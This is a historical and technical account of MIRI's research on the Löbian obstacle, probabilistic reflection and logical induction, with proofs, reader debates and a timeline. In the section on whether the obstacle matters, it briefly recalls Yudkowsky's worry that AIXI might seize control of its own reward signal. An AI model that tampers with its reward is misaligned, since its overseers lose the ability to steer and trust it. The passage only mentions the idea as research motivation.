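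Yudkowsky did not claim that a realistic machine would work as the paper describes. The first four chapters, on the Löbian obstacle, were partly meant to prepare for two problems that the paper leaves unsolved. The first is reasoning with probabilities. A proof stays valid whatever else an agent learns, so one part of the agent can suggest an act and another can check the proof. This division of labour fails with probability estimates, because a new fact may change them. The second problem is that an agent with limited computing power cannot find the best possible act, and a rule that accepts any good enough act is too weak. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program should rewrite itself when it can prove that this is better than continuing to search, but Yudkowsky considered that rule underspecified.

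### Chains without an end

Herreshoff found a descending chain of theories that has no last member. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let ψ(*n*) mean that the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For each *n*, let Tₙ be PA plus every sentence of the form

ψ(*n*) → (if Tₙ₊₁ contains a proof of P, then P).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(*n*) is true for every *n*, and a finite check can confirm each case. Each Tₙ therefore contains a proof of every sentence "if Tₙ₊₁ contains a proof of P, then P". An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

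These theories are not obviously consistent. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that the first proof of a contradiction has the number *k*. Then ψ(*k*) is false, so the extra axioms of T*ₖ* are true by default. T*ₖ*₋₁ adds only that T*ₖ* is trustworthy, which is true, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to T₀. So if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, and ZFC proves this implication. Suppose instead that T₀ contained a contradiction. ZFC could verify that contradiction, and together with the implication this would prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this is impossible unless ZFC is inconsistent.

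The theories are consistent but not true. A further use of Löb's theorem shows that every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Yudkowsky's technical note *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general result that if each theory in an infinite chain proves that the next is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. These models contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number.

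The procrastination paradox shows how an agent can fail by trusting its successor's proofs. Someone must press a button, but it does not matter when. Each day's agent either presses the button or leaves the job to tomorrow's agent, and it prefers to leave it if it can prove that someone will press the button later. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. If today's agent trusts that proof, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, so it leaves the job. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

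Herreshoff's chain allows this. If the agent on day *n* uses Tₙ, each agent can trust the next and wait. The chain never stops, but the false theorem about ZFC amounts to a belief that it stops on some day *k*, when an agent with no later agent to trust will have to press the button itself.

In December 2013 Fallenstein described a similar chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. These theories are true if ZFC is consistent. Consistency is enough when the goal is that some harm never happens, but not when the goal is that something eventually happens, as with the button. If the harm did happen, a finite check could verify it, so a consistent successor could not have a proof that it never would.

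### An unspecified number

Fallenstein's own way around the obstacle, which had appeared in the earlier LessWrong post, is called parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique for writing one piece of code that works for many types of data. Add to PA a symbol κ that stands for some whole number without specifying which. T_κ is PA plus every sentence of the form

κ > 0 → (if T_κ contains a proof of φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)).

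A theorem about κ thus gives the agent only the same statement about κ − 1. T_κ is true for every value of κ, by ordinary induction. The extra axioms are vacuously true when κ is 0, and if everything provable in T_κ is true when κ is *n*, the axioms are also true when κ is *n* + 1.

Suppose the agent may perform an act only if T_κ contains a proof that the act leads to at least κ safe steps. To approve a successor with the same rule, the agent checks for itself that the first step, building the successor, is safe. The successor will act only on a proof that κ further steps are safe, and from this the agent may conclude that κ − 1 steps are safe. Adding the first step gives 1 + (κ − 1) = κ safe steps, as the rule requires. The successor uses the same theory as the agent, so no strength is lost. Since κ could be any number, an outside observer can conclude that the line of agents will stay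 safe for any number of steps.

The limitation is the same as before. For sentences that do not contain κ, such as "Someone will press the button one day", T_κ proves nothing that PA does not, as one can see by setting κ to 0. The agent will not leave the job to its successors forever because of a false proof, but it also cannot approve a successor that really would press the button unless it checks this for itself.

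### Probabilities in place of proofs

Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct "this sentence is not true". Christiano came to the November 2012 workshop with the idea that a theory might still be able to describe its own probabilities. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász spent the week showing that one version after another either could not work or would not help a self-modifying agent. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that survived.

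Let P give each sentence a probability. P is coherent if it gives probability 1 to everything that logic guarantees and if, for any φ and ψ,

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

The language also has a symbol for P, so that there are sentences about probabilities, including their own. One might want P to be exactly right about itself: if P(φ) = *p*, then the sentence "P(φ) = *p*" should have probability 1. This fails for the sentence

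G: P(G) < 0.3.

If P(G) is below 0.3, P is certain of this, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, P is certain of that too, and P(G) is 0. Each case leads to a contradiction. The four therefore weakened the condition to what they called the reflection principle:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then the sentence "*a* < P(φ) < *b*" has probability 1.

When a value lies strictly between two bounds, P must now assign probability 1 to the statement that it does, but P need not assign probability 1 to the exact value. P(G) can then be exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and probability 0.3 to the statement that P(G) is a tiny amount below 0.3.

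To show that such a P exists, the four used a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani about maps that send each point to a set of points. Under certain conditions, some point belongs to the set to which the map sends it. The points here are coherent assignments of probabilities. The map sends each assignment P to the set of all assignments Q that are accurate about P, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to every true statement "*a* < P(φ) < *b*". An assignment that belongs to its own set is accurate about itself. The proof has to establish three things about these sets:

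- There is always at least one such Q. Take a model of the axioms, interpret the symbol for probability as the actual P, and give probability 1 to everything true in that model.
- Any weighted average of two such assignments is another one, since both give probability 1 to the same statements.
- If a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, … approaches P, and each Qᵢ is accurate about Pᵢ, then the limit of the Qᵢ is accurate about P. When P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, so do all Pᵢ(φ) from some point on.

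The third condition explains why the reflection principle uses "<". If the range included its endpoints, P(φ) could equal *a* while every Pᵢ(φ) was slightly below *a*. When Slepnev asked whether ranges with endpoints might allow a stronger result, Yudkowsky said they had tried this a fair bit without success.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result in March as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano presented it at Harvard's logic seminar that October, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) provided a video of the talk.

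### What readers corrected

Yudkowsky asked for comments on LessWrong and received 168. A reader, tickli, pointed out that the main theorem, as stated, was probably trivial, because it required the reflection principle only for sentences that did not mention P, and an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy that. Fallenstein replied that the proof established the stronger claim and that a single mark was missing from the statement. Christiano promised a corrected version and had posted a revised draft at the same address by 26 March.

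Fallenstein noticed a subtler gap in the theorem. It started from axioms in a language without P, so in set theory one could not define a set by a condition about probabilities. Christiano at first thought that allowing such definitions would cause trouble, but after Fallenstein explained the proposal in more detail, he wrote that it was completely right. Other readers found a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces, which the proof needs.

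These comments changed the paper within days. Two of these close readers, Fallenstein and Soares, later wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda. Soares worked through both papers in public before MIRI hired him. He wrote *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* partly to consolidate his own understanding, and meant it for a copy of himself who had not read the paper. His walkthrough of the tiling paper ended with a list of typos and suggestions.

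### What the probabilistic result does not give

The proof shows that a suitable P exists, but not how to calculate one. One reader pointed out that no program that always gives an answer can assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of PA and less than 1/2 to every sentence that PA refutes. Rounding the probabilities therefore would not help.

Armstrong asked whether the system knows that it satisfies the reflection principle. Christiano replied that it does not. The system assigns probability 1 to each instance of the principle but probability 0 to the general statement, even though that statement is true. The lack of exactness did not bother him much, since he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he wrote code. The gap between the instances and the general statement matters more for the research's original purpose, because an agent that wants to approve a successor needs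 a general statement about everything the successor might conclude.

MIRI had said only that a similar approach might work against Löb's theorem and that nobody had explored this yet. Someone who ran a MIRIx workshop in Seattle later investigated it. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse the sentence "this sentence is probably true" by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. In PA, Löb's theorem shows that the corresponding sentence, "this sentence has a proof", does have a proof. In the probabilistic logic, the reflection principle allows the sentence either to be true with probability 1 or to be false with probability 0.

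Drescher, who had sent the Newcomb puzzle to the private decision theory list, considered an agent that uses such a P to make decisions. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. Act A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it should be worth about 9. Act B always pays 5. Drescher described a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle and assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. Since A then has probability 0, the principle doesn't limit what the agent believes would happen if it chose A. It can expect A to pay nothing, which makes B look like the right choice. This is a version of the five-and-ten problem that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

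Fallenstein had run into similar cases and agreed that the reflection principle was too weak for updateless decision theory. In the same reply, Fallenstein suggested setting that theory aside and formalising classical game theory, with an agent that calculates the expected value of each act directly. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano did something close to this with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. An oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, and Kakutani's theorem again shows that such oracles exist. Drescher's comment was therefore part of the discussion that led to a new theory, although Fallenstein had already been working on the same problem. Logical inductors later provided a form of self-trust with probabilities that a program can calculate.

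### Baez and Weaver

Baez wrote about the March draft on Google+, where people shared his post 26 times, and then at greater length on his blog. One LessWrong reader noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, also seemed interested, and said this attention from prominent mathematicians made MIRI more credible. Baez's main contribution was to explain the work to people who did not read LessWrong.

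By then MIRI was looking for more such people. It announced in July that Nate Ackerman of Harvard would attend the December workshop on the Löbian obstacle and probabilistic logic. That October, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook (Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

*Results from MIRI's December workshop* recommended a blog post by Baez as an introduction to the workshop's two main themes, one of which was how to learn from patterns in mathematical facts. The discussion below the announcement includes an example in which the evidence suggests that nine-tenths of the numbers in some range have a certain property. One would expect an arbitrary large number in that range to have the property with probability 0.9, but a method that Abram Demski had proposed gives about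 0.5. The reflection principle does not solve this problem, because it concerns the probabilities P assigns to statements about P, not how evidence should change P.

The most substantial reply from an academic mathematician was Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Weaver describes a machine M that may perform an act only once it has a proof, in a system S, of a sentence that permits the act. Even if M knows that another machine, M′, also uses S and has found such a proof, M cannot conclude that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. A similar problem can arise without a second machine, if M has a short proof that a proof exists but the proof itself is astronomically long.

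Weaver points out that changing the rule about when M may act would easily deal with both cases. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for something harder, a change to S itself, so Weaver adds to PA a predicate for "assertible", which roughly means that one is justified in asserting a sentence. S cannot prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P, but it can prove that whatever is provable is assertible. If M may act once it knows that the permitting sentence is assertible, it can rely on M′ without repeating the work. The system can also handle the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". One can prove that this sentence is false, but about its assertibility one can prove only that if it is assertible, so is a contradiction.

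The weak point is the step from "assertible" to "true". If S proved that step for every sentence, it would also prove "if P is provable, then P", and Löb's theorem would apply again. The agent must therefore act on assertible claims without being able to prove them true. Weaver gave a precise answer to the question in the draft, but MIRI's later work on self-trust used probabilities and did not build on his.

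### Whether the obstacle matters

Many comments on the tiling draft were not about the proofs. One reader compared the paper to a study of how to keep the Chinese economy from changing in ways that make it shrink, since an economy is also a powerful system that improves itself. He could think of a dozen such models, and he thought the effort would do more good elsewhere unless this one was much more likely than the rest to resemble a real AI. He suggested teaching people to reason better, spreading concern for global welfare, or waiting until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

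Yudkowsky replied that he would find a paper about a self-reproducing economy with stable prices interesting. He wanted a formal starting point because people can then state exactly what is missing. For example, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, had helped him explain what he disliked about such agents, including that AIXI might seize control of its own reward signal. If someone answered the tiling paper with a list of five important properties that its agents lacked, he thought that would justify the whole effort. Yudkowsky was defending the model as a way to learn what to ask, so he left open whether it would be relevant, which the critic had wanted evidence for.

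Other readers asked which machines would face the problem. One wrote that any agent that learns about the world is already modifying itself. Another wanted to distinguish learning from self-modification, and imagined an AI that could change its beliefs but not its methods of thinking and deciding. A third thought that self-modification was a distraction and that the important case was an agent that expects its beliefs to change as evidence comes in and wants to know whether its decisions will improve as a result. Such an agent needs some reason to trust its future reasoning, even if it never edits its own code.

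Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in a separate exchange that the obstacle would not matter in practice. He sketched a program with a replaceable part, chooseAction2, and required every proposed replacement to come with a proof that it was safe. The program would have to reject some safe replacements because they have no such proof, but he did not think this was a serious restriction.

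The reply was that MIRI's work had started from exactly this strategy, and that the problem arises when the new chooseAction2 will itself accept replacements based on proofs. Showing that chooseAction2 is safe then requires showing that whatever it proves safe really is safe, which is line 3 of the derivation above. Steinhardt's program avoids this only if the original checker stays in place forever and examines every later change itself.

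The discussion then turned to human beings, who seem to manage without solving the problem. The defender of MIRI's work imagined someone whose mind runs as a computer program and who considers making a billion changes to himself. He might make them and end up with very different values or stop functioning, or he might work out how sure he needed to be of each change and give up because ordinary reasoning could not make him that sure. The defender knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence in most of the changes except through formally verified proofs, but would change their mind about how much the obstacle matters in practice if given a convincing case that such a person could make many changes safely by ordinary reasoning.

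Nobody could test this, since no human mind runs as a computer program. These objections did not change MIRI's plans, and the 2014 agenda still included reasoning about smarter successors. In 2018, Soares claimed there was a solution.

In 2021 the mathematician Morgan Rogers took up the subject in a LessWrong post, "Escaping the Löbian Obstacle". He argued that a formal system alone is a poor model of how an agent inside the world reasons, because the agent also interprets the system's symbols, and the system's soundness depends on how well that interpretation fits the world. In his view, the agent could then hold its trust in a successor as a belief about the world, separate from the formal system it uses for proofs.

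This changes where the trust comes from, but the difficulty can return. If the agent relies on that belief when deciding what to build, the belief is one of its premises. The successor will need the same premise to approve its own successors, so the agent has to trust reasoning that uses it. If the agent wants a proof that such reasoning is sound, it is back at line 3. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski makes a related point about more recent work on trust between agents: one generally cannot show that a desirable property passes to successors by itself, because every other property used in the argument has to pass to them too.

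## How logical induction was found, 2013-2016

No program could calculate the probabilities that Christiano and his colleagues had proved to exist in 2012. The field still lacked a method that a computer could run, however slowly, to give sensible odds on a statement before anyone had proved or refuted it. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who began posting on LessWrong in 2013, found one in February 2016. He later described the discovery, with dates, in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. It is one person's short recollection, and he admits that he cannot remember exactly how much of his first proposal he already had in 2013.

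### A chance meeting

Garrabrant's first LessWrong post, in June 2013, was about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. Then or soon afterwards, he had in mind a reasoner that gives one statement a probability of 0.3 and another 0.6, then discovers that the two are logically equivalent and needs a single probability for both.

Garrabrant's first proposal for logical uncertainty grew out of this. The reasoner finds a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1, adjusts the probabilities if they don't, and repeats this with other sets. Garrabrant conjectured that the process would converge to a particular distribution, but he had no proof.

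In December 2013 Garrabrant described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. Demski thought Garrabrant's proposal was either wrong or equivalent to one of Demski's own, and Garrabrant later agreed, adding that Demski's was better. Demski's proposal had been public since 2012, but the two connected only through the meetup.

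In April 2014, they started the first MIRIx group, to work on logical uncertainty, a month before MIRI announced the programme. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI or applied to one of its workshops, and he later called this dumb. The two gave up on his proposal when they noticed that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. Ordinary conditioning never lowers it, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is true, so P(B | A → B) = P(B) / P(A → B), which is at least P(B).

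### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and talked to Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. During the visit they discussed giving a probability of 1/10 to the claim that a very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the MIRIx group in Los Angeles a new problem he called the Benford test.

Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301). The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its values beyond the first few. Each value still has a definite first digit, and a good reasoner that cannot work it out should assign a probability of 0.301 to that digit being 1.

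The general test uses a list of logical sentences. On day *n*, a program has a limited time, which depends on *n*, to give a probability to the *n*th sentence. Suppose that some of the sentences form a subsequence whose truth and falsehood look random to any sufficiently fast program, and that 30.1% of them are true. The program passes if its probabilities on that subsequence approach 0.301. Because the list contains every other kind of sentence too, the program has to discover which earlier sentences are a fair comparison for the new one, rather than count how many of all the earlier sentences were true.

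The group spent about six months on this without success. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, but it was "really hacky and ugly". He expected writing it up to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job to turn it into a paper. He became a contractor there instead. In May he attended his first MIRI workshop, which set aside time for writing posts for the new Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Writing posts became a large part of how he stayed motivated.

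### Two methods with opposite strengths

Around this time Garrabrant noticed that his algorithm might never settle on a probability, even for a single sentence. Demski's method did settle, and its final probabilities obeyed the laws of probability and logic, a property known as coherence in the limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is a weak requirement on its own, using the example of a program that takes a long time to produce a number. Until the program finishes, a reasoner could be 100% sure that the output is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

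Garrabrant now wanted one method that would both pass the Benford test and be coherent in the limit. He hoped that requiring both would force him to find something less contrived. At MIRI's first summer fellows programme, in July 2015, he defined an intermediate goal, "inductive coherence", a stronger condition meant to produce good behaviour before the limit. He had no algorithm that met it, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method did.

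In November Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It combined the predictions of many "sleeping experts", hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences but may abstain on any day. He noticed that reflective oracles could give a similar effect, because a hypothesis with access to the overall average can repeat it on days when it would otherwise abstain. The traders in the final theory also have access to the combined probabilities and bet only when they disagree with them.

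He joined MIRI full time in December and set himself a stronger version of the Benford test, which his algorithm failed. In January 2016 he found a way to pass it, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

### February 2016

While walking to work one day in February, Garrabrant realised that his two goals were special cases of one condition. The condition is that no gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day, and bets at those odds whenever he likes can win without limit. One type of gambler can win without limit against a reasoner that fails the Benford test, and another type can do so against a reasoner that is not coherent in the limit, so a reasoner that meets the condition must have both properties.

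He told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor, who had worked on reflective oracles the year before, first suggested that the gamblers' bets should vary continuously with the odds. The same day, she and Garrabrant proved that one can construct probabilities that no continuous gambler can exploit, and that continuous gamblers are enough to guarantee both properties. The researchers spent most of the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

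One reader of Garrabrant's account found the leap to betting the most surprising part, and asked how much Dutch-book theorems had contributed to it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used the idea to argue that a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. The thread contains only a guess in reply, but Garrabrant and colleagues call these arguments a key inspiration.

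De Finetti's version is too strict for a limited reasoner, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner has missed can make a sure profit. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had already published calls for a weaker version. A 2013 essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on why philosophers should care about computational complexity, helped suggest weakening it by counting only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can construct quickly.

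In the table, "public" means anyone could read the work at the time. "Semi-public" means a local group, a course or a seminar audience could follow it, and "private" means only the people in the conversation or at MIRI could.

| Date | Step | Openness | What others contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Post on combining probabilities | Public | Nobody named |
| December 2013 | First proposal, described to Demski | Private, through a local meetup | Demski recognised it as wrong or equivalent to his own |
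| April 2014 | First MIRIx group | Semi-public | Demski worked on the conjecture with Garrabrant |
| June 2014 | Write-up of the first proposal | Public | Nobody named |
| August 2014 | Visit to MIRI | Private | Four researchers discussed logical uncertainty with the visitors |
| After August 2014 | Benford test | Semi-public | The Los Angeles group tried to pass it for six months |
| March 2015 | First algorithm that passes | Private | Nobody named |
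| May 2015 | MIRI workshop and forum posts | Private workshop, public posts | MIRI set aside time for writing |
| July 2015 | Inductive coherence | Semi-public | Fallenstein later found a method that achieves it |
| November 2015 | Algorithm with sleeping experts | Semi-public | Nobody named |
| January 2016 | Stronger Benford test | Private | Taylor supplied a lemma |
| February 2016 | The betting condition and the first proof | Private | Taylor suggested continuity and worked out the proof with Garrabrant |
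| February to September 2016 | Work on the paper | Private until publication | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor were coauthors |

Garrabrant does not mention any comment on a public post that changed the work, though his account is brief and may leave some out. The help he describes came from people he met or worked with. LessWrong had brought him and Demski to the same meetup, and the forum gave him a reason to write. The decisive step took place inside MIRI, after more than two and a half years of work in more open settings. The paper also thanks Aaronson, Jan Leike, Vadim Kosoy and ten others for comments and discussions, along with several MIRIx groups. It does not distinguish those who read the finished proof from those who had discussed earlier attempts.

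### Beliefs as prices

The theory describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities once a day. It draws on a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never retracts one. Dₙ is the set of all sentences output by day *n*. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner is supposed to predict these theorems before they appear.

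On day *n* the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at its current price. A price of 0.75 therefore represents a 75% probability. The sequence of prices is called the *market*.

A *trader* is a program that produces a set of orders each day. The size of each order may depend on prices up to and including that day's, but must vary continuously with them. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. This restriction is necessary because a trader with unlimited time could exploit any computable market by calculating its future prices, finding out which sentences are true, and betting accordingly.

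Many sentences may never be proved or refuted, so one cannot judge a trader by cash alone. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every world that is still plausible on day *n*, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. In each of these worlds, the trader's net worth is its cash plus $1 for every share it owns in a true sentence, minus $1 for every such share it has sold without owning. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it can win any amount while risking only a fixed amount.

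Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence appears in the deductive process on day 10. The trader's lowest possible net worth is −$4.50, on day 9, in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 onwards, no such world is plausible. By day 100, the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

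The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

### A price that never settles

If the price of a sentence φ swings between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader can buy one share whenever the price is low and sell it whenever the price is high.

| Day | Price | Trade | Cash | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
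|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | buy 1 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 2 | $0.60 | sell 1 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 3 | $0.40 | buy 1 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 4 | $0.60 | sell 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Each complete swing earns 20 cents, so after 100 swings the trader has $20. Its net worth never falls below −$0.40 and has no upper limit. It exploits the market without estimating whether φ is true.

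The strategy "buy one share if the price is below 0.50" jumps from no shares to one, so it breaks the rule that orders must vary continuously with the price. The trader can instead phase its orders in. It starts to buy when the price falls below 0.45, and at 0.40 or less it buys enough to own one full share. At 0.42, it buys 60% of the amount it still needs to own a full share. It sells in the same gradual way between 0.55 and 0.60.

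To count as exploiting the market, a trader must also have a limit on its possible losses. Suppose the price stays low for a while before each rise, and a trader buys 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It makes $2 on the first batch and $20 on the second, but then spends $400 on the third, so its net worth could be as low as −$378. Later batches would put still more at risk. This trader makes a profit every time, but it does not count as exploiting the market because its possible losses have no limit. The trader in the earlier example has limited losses because it never owns more than one share.

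The same strategy works against any price that fails to settle. For some *p* and some positive ε, such a price must fall below *p* − ε and rise above *p* + ε infinitely often. The trader buys only below *p* − ε/2 and sells only above *p* + ε/2, so it trades each share at a price at least ε/2 better than *p*. After trading a total of *s* shares, its cash is at least −*p* + *s* × ε/2. Since *s* grows without bound, so does the cash. This trader is efficient, so it cannot exist in a logical inductor. Every price therefore converges to some limit P∞(φ).

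### Prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, a program can produce a market that meets the criterion. Their construction has three parts.

The first part sets prices against a single trader whose orders for the day are known in advance. This is difficult because the orders depend on the prices. If a trader could buy the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 0.50" at any price below 0.50 and sell it at any price from 0.50 up, the trader would make money at every price. But orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

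To find such prices for all the traded sentences at once, consider this adjustment:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of φ shares the trader would buy at the old prices,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase, and any result above 1 or below 0 becomes 1 or 0. Luitzen Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost the full $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing. Neither kind of trade can make a profit in any world.

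For example, a trader that buys 2 × (0.70 − price) shares in φ buys when the price is below 0.70 and sells when it is above. The only fixed point is 0.70, where it does nothing. If the trader instead buys one share at any price, the price goes to 1.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. The trader's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it cannot exploit the market.

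The second part gives each trader a budget. The market has to withstand infinitely many traders, and simply adding their orders together could let one trader's losses hide another's gains. The program takes a trader and a budget of *b* dollars, and scales down any order that could take the trader's net worth below −*b* dollars in a plausible world. If the trader's unscaled strategy would already have lost *b* dollars, the trader has to stop trading. A trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, so a large enough budget will not affect it.

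The third part combines all efficient traders into one firm. It lists them by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit, and treats a program that overruns its limit as placing no orders. On day *n* the firm uses the first *n* traders on this list. It includes trader number *k* once for each budget *b* = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies the resulting orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. On any given day, large enough budgets don't change a trader's orders, so this infinite sum reduces to a finite calculation.

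The firm can lose at most the sum of *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all *k* and *b*, which is $2. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains while losing at most $2 on all the others, so the firm would exploit the market too. But each day the program sets prices against the firm, so the firm can never gain more than $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

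### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They aimed for only two of these when designing the algorithm, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and ten others turned out to follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the market lacked the property.

**Coherence in the limit.** Suppose φ has a proof, but the price of φ approaches 0.90. Once the proof has appeared, a trader can buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents each time. So a theorem's price must approach 1, and for similar reasons a refutable sentence's price must approach 0. If φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, the price of "φ or ψ" must approach the sum of their prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. The limiting prices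 therefore form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence.

A sentence with neither a proof nor a refutation has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price approached 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares, all of which might still pay out.

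A logical inductor can assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … is easy to write down, the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs are enormously long and the deductive process will not reach φₙ until much later. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 although nobody can prove this in general. For each new input, a logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to the output being 0, 1 or 2, without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

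**Pseudorandom sequences.** Suppose a fraction *p* of the sentences in an easily generated sequence are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price of the *n*th sentence, φₙ, on day *n* approaches *p*. If very late digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, a logical inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of 0.10. If the price were 0.05, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for it to settle before buying the next, and make an average of 5 cents per share. Each answer might take an immensely long time to arrive, but the definition of exploitation has no deadline. A logical inductor passes the Benford test for the same reason.

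By a related theorem on calibration, the fraction of true sentences among those a logical inductor prices at about 0.80 approaches 0.80, provided that the fraction converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and one unpredictable digit per block decides whether all its sentences are true or all are false. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence in advance, yet after a long block of true sentences the reasoner looks badly calibrated. No efficient method could do better on such a sequence.

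**Beliefs about itself.** The market also has to price sentences about its own prices. An example is "The price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.80", with a new version for each day. The price on day *n* approaches 0.80, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it will fall on. The 2012 probabilities handled such sentences in much the same way, but here a program can calculate the prices.

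A logical inductor also learns to trust its later opinions. Its price for φ today comes close to what it expects, on average, to think on a given later day. Roughly speaking, it also satisfies

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*, with an error that shrinks over time.

If the reasoner learned that it would later consider φ more than 95% likely, it would consider φ at least about 95% likely now. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than *p*" with a gradual one, because the sharp version is false. For example, suppose φ is the sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that probability now.

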